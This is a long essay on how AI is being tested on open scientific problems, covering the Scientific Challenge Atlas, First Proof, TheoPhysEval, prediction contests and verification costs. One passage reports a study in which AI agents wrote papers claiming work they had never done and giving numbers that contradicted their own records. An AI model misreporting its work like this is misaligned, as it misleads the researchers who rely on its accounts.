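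Repeating a study requires new participants, which more computing can't supply, and the repeat often fails to reproduce the original result. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 psychology studies. 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. An AI model that could predict which results would hold up would help researchers decide which studies to repeat.

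Some evidence suggests that models can predict the results of experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments run on representative samples of Americans. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. Some of these experiments might have been described in GPT-4's training data, but the correlation was just as high for the unpublished ones. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur was better than psychologists' existing models at predicting the choices of people who weren't in its training data.

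A language model can predict survey experiments well and Dutch births poorly because an experiment's result is an average. If 1,000 people read a message, their individual quirks largely cancel out, and the average is about 30 times less uncertain than one person's answer. Survey experiments also measure the response within minutes, so events such as a parent's death or a child's move to the basement have no time to affect the result.

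Forecasts like these can't replace the experiments, because researchers need to run some experiments to catch the model's mistakes. But they could use the model to screen many possible messages and then test the few that look best, as Google's team used a weak check to narrow down the answers to Erdős problems. The experiments supply the causal evidence, because researchers chose at random who read which message.

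Nobody can run that experiment for the immigration question. An AI agent could probably rerun all 1,253 models today and reproduce the 73 teams' numbers, but the teams would still disagree.

### Answers that expire

Mathematicians would expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to stay valid, but an answer about society may be right when researchers publish it and wrong twenty years later because people have changed.

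Most contests avoid the difficulty of predicting a later period from an earlier one. In the Fragile Families Challenge, teams learned from the outcomes of some 15-year-olds and predicted those of others at the same age. PreFer's teams likewise learned from births in the same three years they had to predict. But a social worker who wants to know which children will be in trouble in 2032 can learn only from children who have already grown up. Cantrell and colleagues warn that patterns may change in the meantime, so models in actual use may score even lower than theirs did.

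A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose a model identifies 100 families that each have a 50% chance of eviction, and the city offers them rent assistance that prevents half the evictions. About 25 families lose their homes instead of 50. Someone who scored the model afterwards would conclude that it had overstated the risk by a factor of two, even though the forecast was right and useful. To test the forecast's accuracy, the city would have to leave some families without help, which it might not be willing to do.

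Policies can alter the patterns that researchers used to design them. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data are an unreliable guide to a new policy's effects, because people change their behaviour once they expect the policy. A study might find that families with savings are rarely evicted. If a city then gave rent support only to families without savings, some would stop saving, and the old pattern would no longer hold.

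Explanations can go out of date too. At the Harvard symposium, Goldin attributed part of the pay gap to jobs in which one person working 70 hours a week earns more than two people working 35 hours each. Such jobs would explain less of the gap if employers found them easier to divide. Her account of the earlier period could still be correct, so a list of open problems in social science would need to give a place and a period for each question. "Why do women earn less than men?" could become an open question again after every large change in working life. Asking only about the United States in 2010 could in principle produce a lasting answer, though economists might find that narrower question less interesting.

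Dutch registers are updated continuously, so Sivak and colleagues propose rerunning PreFer on each new group of residents. Researchers could then see whether newer models do better and whether births become easier or harder to predict. To separate the two, they would also have to rerun the old models. If a model trained on births from 2021 to 2023 did much worse on births a few years later, the reasons people have children had probably begun to change.

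## The Scientific Challenge Atlas

The Scientific Challenge Atlas is a public registry of open problems that began at the University of Michigan in 2026. Its founders want it to do for the rest of science what Thomas Bloom's website did for Erdős's questions. They accept a problem only if someone could solve it without new experiments or observations and other people could then check the answer. A question about why women earn less than men would probably not qualify.

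The Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering (MICDE) hosts the Atlas. Its director is Karthik Duraisamy, a professor of aerospace, mechanical and nuclear engineering, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI, computation and scientific discovery* (2025). MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* lists OpenAI and two US national laboratories, Los Alamos and Argonne, as partners outside the university. Anyone can propose a problem, and editors assess the proposals. In September the page described the Atlas as "model-agnostic and community governed" but didn't name the editors or explain how the community governs them.

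### Three regimes

MICDE divides scientific problems into three regimes. Regime A is pure reasoning, where existing data and theory contain the answer but nobody has had time to combine them. Newton's Latin version of a French alchemical passage was a small problem of this kind, since both texts existed and someone only had to connect them.

Biologists have fewer clean examples. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes an October project in which agents searched existing data from millions of brain cells. The agents found promising connections, but the researchers still need experiments to learn which are real. Existing data can also be hard to use. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU to Host Challenge to Put Scientific Data to Work With AI* (2026) announces a contest to deal with scientific data that are fragmented, incompatible or undocumented.

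Regime B is a search through a huge number of possibilities using a model that scientists already trust, such as a simulation of how atoms move. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run complex materials simulations from start to finish.

In this regime, the value of a search depends on how far the simulation can be trusted. Suppose a search covers a million materials, of which ten have the desired property. The simulation passes all ten, but also one in a thousand of the others. About 1,010 materials pass, and only 1% of them have the property. An independent group that reran the simulation would get the same 1,010, because it would repeat the same errors. Identifying the ten would take new laboratory measurements.

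Regime C, which MICDE leaves out, covers problems that need new measurements because the existing data don't determine the answer or the models aren't reliable enough. Examples include the problems from Edison Scientific and FutureHouse that call for a new enzyme or a revived mouse.

An earlier version of MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* described the problems it excluded as "waiting on the world" and those it included as "waiting on the decision", meaning a decision to work on them and spend enough on computing. It acknowledged that an answer might still require a deep new theory. The Riemann hypothesis would have qualified for the second group in 1859 and is still unproved, so a problem can stay in that group for a very long time.

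It can also be hard to tell which regime a problem belongs to. Mathematicians rarely have to ask whether they need more data, but a biologist with an old dataset may not know whether it contains the answer until somebody finds the answer or shows that two explanations fit the data equally well.

### The form of an entry

MICDE's *Problem Submission Template* (2026) begins with an exact question. The submitter then describes the answer shape, which is the form a complete answer would take, such as a number, a yes-or-no decision, a bound or a classification. For a yes-or-no question, the submitter must specify what a valid demonstration of either outcome would contain. This would have caught some of the ambiguities in Erdős's problems, such as which kind of density he meant in Problem 125.

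The submitter then explains why the problem matters and why AI could solve it from the public record. The verification path describes how an independent group could reproduce and check an answer, and which data, code and intermediate results it would need. Finally, the submitter estimates the computing and reasoning required to solve the problem. MICDE doesn't ask what a check would cost, although in many fields checking an answer costs more than finding it.

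A recent experiment suggests that the checkers will need the code and data as well as the write-up. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested AI agents on unpublished ideas from scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist contributed an idea for following up their own work and the conditions a follow-up paper had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Someone who read only the papers could easily have missed these problems.

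### Two entries, tested

At the end of August 2026, MICDE's *The Atlas* had four entries, all in theoretical physics, and MICDE wants it to eventually have thousands. Materials was listed as "coming soon", and biology and computational science had no entries. MICDE invited people to email solutions, but all four problems were still open.

The first entry, TP1, concerns the seven-loop ultraviolet behaviour of maximal supergravity. Physicists calculate how particles scatter by adding up corrections, sorted by the number of loops in their diagrams. Each extra loop makes the calculation much harder. In ordinary theories of gravity, some corrections are infinite in a way physicists can't fix. Maximal supergravity adds other particles whose contributions cancel many of the infinities. If they all cancelled, the theory might describe gravity at the smallest scales without string theory, as 4gravitons'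 *The Road to Seven-Loop Supergravity* (2017) explains.

*The Road to Seven Loops in N = 8 SUGRA* (Edison, 2023) summarises why seven loops matter. In four dimensions (three of space and one of time), seven loops is where the theory's known symmetries first allow an infinity. In two related theories, the symmetries allowed similar infinities at three and four loops, but physicists proved that they unexpectedly cancel. A 2018 five-loop calculation for maximal supergravity, in a different number of dimensions, found no such cancellation. So physicists have some reason to expect either an infinity or a cancellation at seven loops.

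TP3, the other entry tested here, comes from algebraic geometry. The problem is whether the Hodge numbers of projective Calabi–Yau threefolds are uniformly bounded, meaning that a single limit holds for all of these threefolds. They are six-dimensional shapes that string theorists use to model extra dimensions of space. Two of the Hodge numbers count, roughly, the independent ways of changing a shape's size and its form.

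*On the Hodge structure of elliptically fibered Calabi-Yau threefolds* (2012) describes a list of 473.8 million families of Calabi-Yau threefolds, which have only 30,108 different pairs of Hodge numbers. So much repetition makes a limit on the size of these numbers plausible, but all the families come from one construction, and another might give larger Hodge numbers.

Both questions can be made exact, and a solver would have to show something different for each possible answer:

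| Answer | What the solver must supply |
|---|---|
| TP1: there is an infinity | A coefficient that is definitely not zero |
| TP1: there is no infinity | A coefficient that is exactly zero |
| TP3: the numbers have a limit | A proof that covers every such shape, including those nobody has found |
| TP3: they have no limit | An endless family of shapes with ever larger Hodge numbers, and a proof that they grow |

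For TP1, a calculation accurate to ten digits could show that the coefficient isn't zero. Showing that it is zero would take exact arithmetic or a proof, because a nonzero value might be too small for the calculation to detect.

An independent group could check part of a TP1 solution cheaply. The formula that physicists integrate must match simpler, known results in certain special cases, and a program can test this with random numbers. To check the rest, the group would probably have to repeat the integration with its own code. If this took two physicists three months at $800 a day each, and a million processor-hours at four cents each, it would cost about $136,000. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, since nobody has done a calculation this large.

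For TP3, two referees working for four weeks each would cost $32,000 at the same daily rate. A Lean proof could save them from checking each step, but someone would still have to check that the formal statement was right. Hodge numbers rely on some of the same theory as the Hodge conjecture, so the statement might need many new definitions.

So both entries pass, though either check would take more work than running an existing Lean file. But exactness doesn't make a problem important. TP2 is to calculate the nine-loop version of a quantity in a simplified theory of particles. *Bootstrapping a stress-tensor form factor through eight loops* had already reported a calculation of a quantity of this kind to eight loops, and Dixon (2025) presented a related result in *Another 8 Loop Form Factor in Planar N=4 SYM*. A ninth loop would be a remarkable calculation, but physicists might learn more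 from a new method than from the result.

### What the entry rule leaves out

All four entries are so mathematical that they provide little evidence about whether the Erdős model works in the rest of science. The empty biology section is not surprising. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that checking a candidate solution in mathematics takes almost no time or money, whereas each biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

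Even protein structure prediction would have been a borderline case. AlphaFold 2 made its predictions without new experiments, but CASP's assessors needed new measurements to check them. MICDE excludes problems that require new data to solve, but doesn't make clear whether it also excludes those that require new data only to check the answer. If it allows them, far more biology would qualify.

The entry rule also makes it hard to test the idea behind the Atlas. MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* hypothesizes that a meaningful fraction of important unsolved problems need only more reasoning and computing to be solved. Even if the Atlas grows to 1,000 entries, nobody will be able to calculate that fraction without knowing how many important problems didn't qualify. The editors could estimate it by choosing the important problems in a field first and then sorting them into the three regimes.

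Some historical problems would meet the requirements. An entry for an unbroken Enigma message would give the ciphertext and define the answer as a key and a readable plaintext, which anyone could check with a simulator. The editors might reject it as unimportant, since the messages are often routine. Yale's album would have been harder to accept because the decisive diary was on microfilm, which a model couldn't read. An entry on the causes of the First World War would fail because there is no way to verify an answer.

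In social science, the question about immigration and the welfare state would satisfy the rule on data, but 73 teams with the same data couldn't agree on the answer. The Fragile Families Challenge had an excellent check only because the organisers kept some outcomes secret, which isn't possible when the decisive evidence is already public. Economists and sociologists could submit narrower questions, such as whether a published result holds under a specified set of changes to the analysis.

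### Pillar VC's Encode Challengescape

On 20 July, the venture capital firm Pillar VC announced the Encode: AI for Science Challengescape, a directory meant to connect people who want to work on AI for science with laboratories that need them (*Launching*, 2026). In the previous year, more than 640 people had applied for the firm's fellowships in AI for science, and it could fund ten. Laboratories had data and questions but struggled to find people with the right AI skills. More than 120 researchers had joined the directory by its launch.

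Each problem comes from a researcher whose laboratory has relevant data and expertise, and solvers can write to a named contact. The contact may know which approaches have already failed, or that a colleague has already solved the problem. The laboratory may also be able to run new experiments, so the directory can include problems that MICDE puts in Regime C.

This arrangement suits researchers who don't yet know exactly what to ask, whereas a question written for the Atlas has to be exact before anyone starts. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* reports that Mike Frumkin, who founded Google Accelerated Science, considers the ability to generate data even more valuable than a fixed dataset. Researchers may not know at first what a model should optimise, or even which problem matters most, and they often find out by going back and forth between experiments and computing.

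But Pillar VC's announcement sets no conditions for a solution, so outsiders would find it hard to count successes or compare AI systems. The laboratory that posed a problem may be the only judge of whether it has been solved. Pillar VC also has a commercial interest in which problems it chooses, because it wants its fellows to turn research into "venture-scale companies", and work on a problem like seven-loop supergravity seems unlikely to lead to one.

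### Who chooses the problems

Krier and Wang argue in *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* that challenges and evaluations have shaped AI alongside data and computing power, and give CASP as an example. The journal *Science* covered the Atlas in an article about which scientific problem AI should tackle next. If the Atlas becomes a standard answer to that question, its partners will have considerable influence over what AI researchers work on.

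OpenAI is a partner in the Atlas and a likely contestant. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results from its models in October, including one on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The company may therefore attempt problems in the only field where the Atlas has entries.

Suppose a company privately tries its model on 100 problems and solves ten. It then proposes those ten for a public list, along with ten that it couldn't solve. When it announces its solutions a few months later, its success rate appears to be 50%, though it was really 10%. The result would be misleading even if every problem were exact and important and every proof were correct. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this with the Atlas.

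The incentive could extend beyond publicity, because a company that sells AI has an obvious interest in how much AI is found to matter for science. In the earlier version of its proposal, MICDE hoped that the findings would inform "how strongly nations should support the use of frontier AI". Later versions dropped that sentence but kept the aim of evaluating AI's importance to science.

There are good reasons to involve AI companies anyway. Their researchers know which problems are just out of reach and have the computing power to attempt them. These companies also write their own tests. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes one for biology, which the company considers especially hard to test because there are often many right ways to do something. A public list with outside partners is at least easier for others to inspect than a company's own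 test.

Other lists divide the work between people and language models differently. Erdős posed his problems before language models existed, so he couldn't have chosen them to suit one. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians to judge the importance of its open problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI sells access to its checking programs to anyone and spends most of the money paying mathematicians. ProofAtlas has language models rank the problems, and gives slightly more weight to the rankings from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models than to those from two Chinese model families.

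CASP's assessors can't compete in the part of the contest they judge, and this rule is the most useful precedent for the Atlas. MICDE could similarly keep OpenAI's staff out of decisions about which problems to accept and whether a solution is right, while still letting them suggest problems. It already plans to mark a new version when it changes a problem's wording, so that nobody can quietly make the problem easier. It could also publish who proposed each problem and ask every partner to declare whether its models had tried the problem before it was listed.

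## What the cases share and where they differ

Only some of the cases so far had public lists of exactly stated problems. The cost of checking an answer varied even more. The costs below are rough estimates that assume an expert's day costs $800.

| Case | Public list | Exact statements | Digital material | One check | How the check can go wrong | What AI achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Hours to days of experts' time, or a Lean run | Misread questions, overlooked older solutions | About 100 entries closed by February 2026, mostly by finding old solutions; many new proofs since |
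| OpenAI's October release | In part | Mostly | Yes | A Lean run, or a week's reading ($4,000) | Missed errors in papers without Lean code | Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Five hours, $25 | Almost never, once people have vetted the statement | A proof |
| Old ciphers | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Seconds, given a key | Short messages fit many keys | Most of Tomokiyo's list |
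| Album of 1808 | No | Yes | Partly | Ordering and reading one diary | A fellow traveller with similar handwriting | The artist's name, which two people already knew |
| Causes of the First World War | No | No | Partly | None that historians accept | Not applicable | No settled answer |
| Protein shapes (CASP) | New targets every two years | Yes | Yes | Months of laboratory work per target, about $40 per submission | Crystals can distort a protein | Near-experimental accuracy for many single proteins in 2020 |
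| Virtual Cell Challenge | New targets each year | Yes | Yes | Seconds, after a large experiment | The score can reward the wrong thing | Little more than measurements from other cells already show |
| Biology's twelve problems | Yes | Mostly | Partly | 4 to 12 weeks, $24,000 to $53,000, for three of them | Faulty experiments reject good designs | No known solution |
| Fragile Families Challenge | Six outcomes | Yes | Yes | Seconds | Almost never | R² of 0.23 at best |
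| Immigration and welfare | No | Partly | Yes | None that settles the question | Not applicable | No settled answer |
| Scientific Challenge Atlas | Yes | Yes | Yes | One to three months, $32,000 to $136,000, for two of them | Mistakes in long calculations | All four problems open in August |

AI has mostly done best where checks are easy and rarely wrong. A public list of problems seems to have mattered less. For example, a model named the artist of Yale's album, though nobody had listed it as an open problem. The biology list and the Atlas are public but have produced little so far, though both are less than a year old. The Fragile Families Challenge showed that a good check isn't enough either.

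Mathematicians and codebreakers had both lists of unsolved problems and good ways to check answers, so we can't tell from their successes which mattered more. Two tests from 2026 are more useful because their questions had checkable answers but had never been on a public list.

### First Proof

A group of mathematicians runs First Proof, a series of tests of AI on research questions. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, which posed ten questions from their own work. They had found the answers but not published them, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time while people tried the questions with AI models.

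Anyone could take part, and the organisers didn't grade the answers. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the models together solved at least six of the ten problems, but some answers were nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much mathematicians had helped. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked in Scientific American how anyone could judge which part was human once people were involved.

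For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected problems that other mathematicians had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. None of the models the organisers tried beforehand solved any of the final ten. Four systems then had 24 hours to work on the problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. Thirty referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. According to *Nature*, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems missing from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

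The third round, in October, worked much the same way, with five systems and proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof (2026) announced that at least one system had solved each problem.

| Round | Who ran the systems | Problems that at least one system solved | Best system | OpenAI's model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Participants | At least 6 | Unclear | At least 5, by OpenAI's estimate |
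| June | Organisers | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| October | Organisers | 10 | 9 | 7 |

The problems changed each time, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement in four months is large.

Even expert referees needed rules about what counted as correct. In June a solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error was minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and that the correction would not need review. The organisers also told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof for bad writing or missing citations. One solution to Problem 2 therefore passed even though it did not cite a paper by Richard Schwartz that it followed so closely that it reused his labels. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a journal would probably have immediately rejected such a paper from a human author.

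Problem 3 was to find every probability p for which a certain inequality holds, and nobody knew the full answer. The contributors could prove it for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One harness proved it for other values, including an apparently new family, but missed the connection that the contributors considered their main idea. All three referees recommended only minor revisions. They had to judge whether a different partial answer was good enough, which Lean could not have checked.

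In October the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), scores ran from −1 to 1, 0.5 or more counted as correct, and a system scored zero if it declined to answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Anthropic's entry, Siege, withheld five answers. Three of its five submissions were correct, compared with seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten, so withholding answers doesn't seem to have made its submissions more reliable, though the numbers are small.

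GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36, or $3.60 each. Thirty referees meeting for two days at $800 a day each would cost $48,000, or more than $1,000 for each solution. Checking one of Astra's proofs would therefore cost roughly 300 times as much as producing it.

AI didn't need a public list to solve these problems. But each contributor had written down an exact question and knew that it had a fairly short answer. For most open problems, nobody knows whether such an answer exists, so First Proof can't show how well models would do without someone to choose and state the questions.

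### TheoPhysEval

In October, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, from fluid flow to gravity. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Most require applying a known method to a new case. One is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions. The organisers advised contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them.

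A program can check the answers because they are numbers or sequences of numbers that are hard to guess. One contributor originally asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. The answer was a formula, which two people might write in different ways, so the organisers specified the axion's mass and other quantities and asked for the resulting number.

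| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem with web search. Each model ran only once in each condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

When the contributors rechecked several more problems that GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got wrong, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. The model's answers were right. If three of the 50 reference answers had stayed wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 94%. The organisers also accepted more than one answer to two questions that they found had left a convention unspecified.

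The check was nearly free to run, but someone had to work out each answer first. At a day per answer, the whole set would cost $40,000. An open problem has no answer key, so physicists would have to check a solution some other way, perhaps by repeating the calculation with separate code.

Chandra and colleagues also considered why agents that calculate this well hadn't yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Before physicists can do a concrete calculation, they usually have to build a theory, decide what to ask of it and turn that question into one they can calculate. In the team's experience, agents tend to propose problems about details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. The team couldn't measure either weakness, and other physicists may have had different experiences.

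If this explanation is right, physicists could benefit from lists such as the Atlas, which supply exact questions that somebody considers important. Chandra and colleagues cite a September report, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, as an example of agents solving a well-defined problem on their own. One of the Atlas's first four entries is also a nine-loop calculation, though it may not be the same one.

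Researchers could measure what a good list adds by testing the same model on problems chosen by experts and on conjectures picked at random from ordinary papers. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) covers the second part, with conjectures from the OpenConjecture collection. The experts' problems would have to be about as hard as the conjectures, or the comparison would mostly measure difficulty.

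### Testing the other explanations

The supply of written reasoning does not seem to explain why mathematics came before theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra lost only three correct answers when it worked without web search, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, yet they had seen no autonomous breakthrough in the field. Published work does help to explain which problems models can solve. In First Proof's second round, systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results, and three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting Schwartz's proof. None made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry that had taken its contributor about two weeks of part-time work.

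The need for experiments explains much of the delay in biology, but not in theoretical physics or history. Historians, for example, don't need experiments to debate the events of 1914. AlphaFold 2 succeeded in biology, an experimental science, because it could learn from measurements other people had already made. So experiments slow AI down mainly when researchers need new ones to find or check an answer.

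Companies' priorities matter too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes First Proof as a response to companies' growing fixation on advanced mathematics as a benchmark. More computing also produces better results. The best system in October was ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that used GPT-6 Astra along with models from Anthropic and Google, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). It cost $1,888, about 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, and solved two more problems. OpenAI's own effort is harder to judge because only ten of the proofs in its October release came with the prompts, as Leech and colleagues note.

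But company priorities can't explain everything. A hobbyist broke the Enigma message and a historian identified the artist of the album, both with general-purpose models. Companies have also worked on biology, where Anthropic's 950 agents found an enzyme system whose function nobody yet knew. And company priorities may be partly an effect of easy checking, because a company looking for an impressive result has good reason to choose a field where it can quickly find out whether it has one.

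Models may also learn skills from mathematics and programming that they can use in other fields. Models have written an Enigma simulator and used arithmetic to correct a merchant's daybook. Humphries used a model that he suspected OpenAI had trained heavily on tasks with definite answers, yet it also did well with diaries and footnotes. If such skills transfer, models can improve in a field that has no automatic check of its own, though its researchers still need some way to tell which answers to believe.

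These cases can't show how much transfers, because models also learn directly about codes and diaries. Researchers could measure the transfer by training two copies of a model on the same text and giving only one extra practice on mathematics and code. They could then test both on historical questions whose answers are known but unpublished, such as the artist's name that Zettek and Patterson had kept to themselves.

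### Jason Wei's "verifier's law"

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives a strong version of the view that checking is what matters. According to his law, the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that has a solution and is easy to check. He lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

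- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of a check closely matches the quality of the solution.
- A check can rank solutions as better or worse.

Wei reasons that models learn most from tasks like these because they can make many attempts and get useful feedback on each. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, likewise considers verifiability the best guide to what AI can learn to do. Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key.

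First Proof's October results provide some of the best support for the law, because referees judged the same documents for both correctness and exposition. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its responses received a negative average score for exposition. Programs can often check whether an answer is right, but scoring the clarity of writing automatically is much harder. Differences in subject or in the need for experiments can't explain this gap, though it may exist because AI companies have put less effort into teaching models to write clear proofs.

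In the Fragile Families Challenge, a computer could score and rank predictions immediately, but the predictions stayed poor. This doesn't refute the law, which covers only tasks that are possible to solve, because predicting a child's grades well from those data may be impossible. But this exception makes the law hard to test, since anyone can defend it by declaring a failed task impossible.

A fair test of the law needs independent evidence that a task is possible. The PreFer organisers' estimate that a model could predict births much better than their best entry did is some evidence of this. If much stronger models made no progress over several years, that would count only somewhat against the law, because the real limit may be lower than the estimate. It would count more if models kept failing, after years of serious training, at a task that people already do well and a program can mark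 in seconds.

The law would also be doubtful if AI improved fastest at tasks that are hard to check. First Proof is a mild example, because its referees had to read proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and models still got most of them right. A defender could reply that the models had practised on other problems with automatic checks. That may be true, but if practice in one field improves results in another, the law is less useful for predicting which fields will be next, because a field's progress doesn't depend only on its own checks.

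### A growing backlog of hypotheses

Many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). The scientists also reported a substantial need to check AI's output.

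A laboratory's backlog of hypotheses can grow without leading to more discoveries. Suppose the staff think of 12 hypotheses a month and can test 10, so the backlog grows by two. With AI they think of 20 but can still test only 10. The backlog then grows by 10 a month, and the staff learn no more than before unless they get better at choosing what to test. If AI helped them pick hypotheses that were twice as likely to be right, they would confirm twice as many with the same 10 tests.

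The survey relies on scientists' own estimates of the time they saved, and several of its authors work for Google, which sells AI. A longer backlog may also contain many ideas that nobody would have bothered to write down before. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Liao and Shan work for OpenAI, but the three warn that speeding up only some tasks may do little for science if other essential ones remain slow. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI has been less helpful in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery still depends partly on tasks that AI may not yet do very well.

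### Institutions and shared data

If testing is now the slow part, better models alone may not speed up science much. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. It also calls for data that agents can use and for ways to keep peer review working. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that some laboratories could let AI agents order experiments through software. Fields would then speed up at different rates, depending on how well they could remove delays in testing.

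Most of the successes in the table depended on work people had shared before the models were any good. Mathematicians built Mathlib, biologists deposited protein structures for decades, and Weierud published the Enigma messages along with the keys others had recovered. Where no such collection exists, a company can't quickly make up for it with a better model, especially if the material is still in an archive or a private notebook.

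However, a field can have shared data and a good check for years without making much progress. Biologists had both for decades before AlphaFold 2, and many of the 68 Erdős conjectures were settled only with stronger models or more computing. Institutions and shared data probably matter most once models are good enough to use them, which is now true in more fields than it was a year ago.

Access to computing also affects who can take part. First Proof's October round included a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The system cost about $2,000 and solved none of the problems. First Proof warns that the cost of the best results may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues have a similar concern about theoretical physics, which has traditionally needed less money than experimental work.

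Checking also needs funding, and AI companies are an obvious source. First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it tests, along with grants from foundations and public money from DARPA, a US defence research agency. In the second round, it gave referees modest research funding but didn't use company donations to pay its editors or directors. It also published the problems, the solutions and the referees' reports so that other mathematicians could check the grading.
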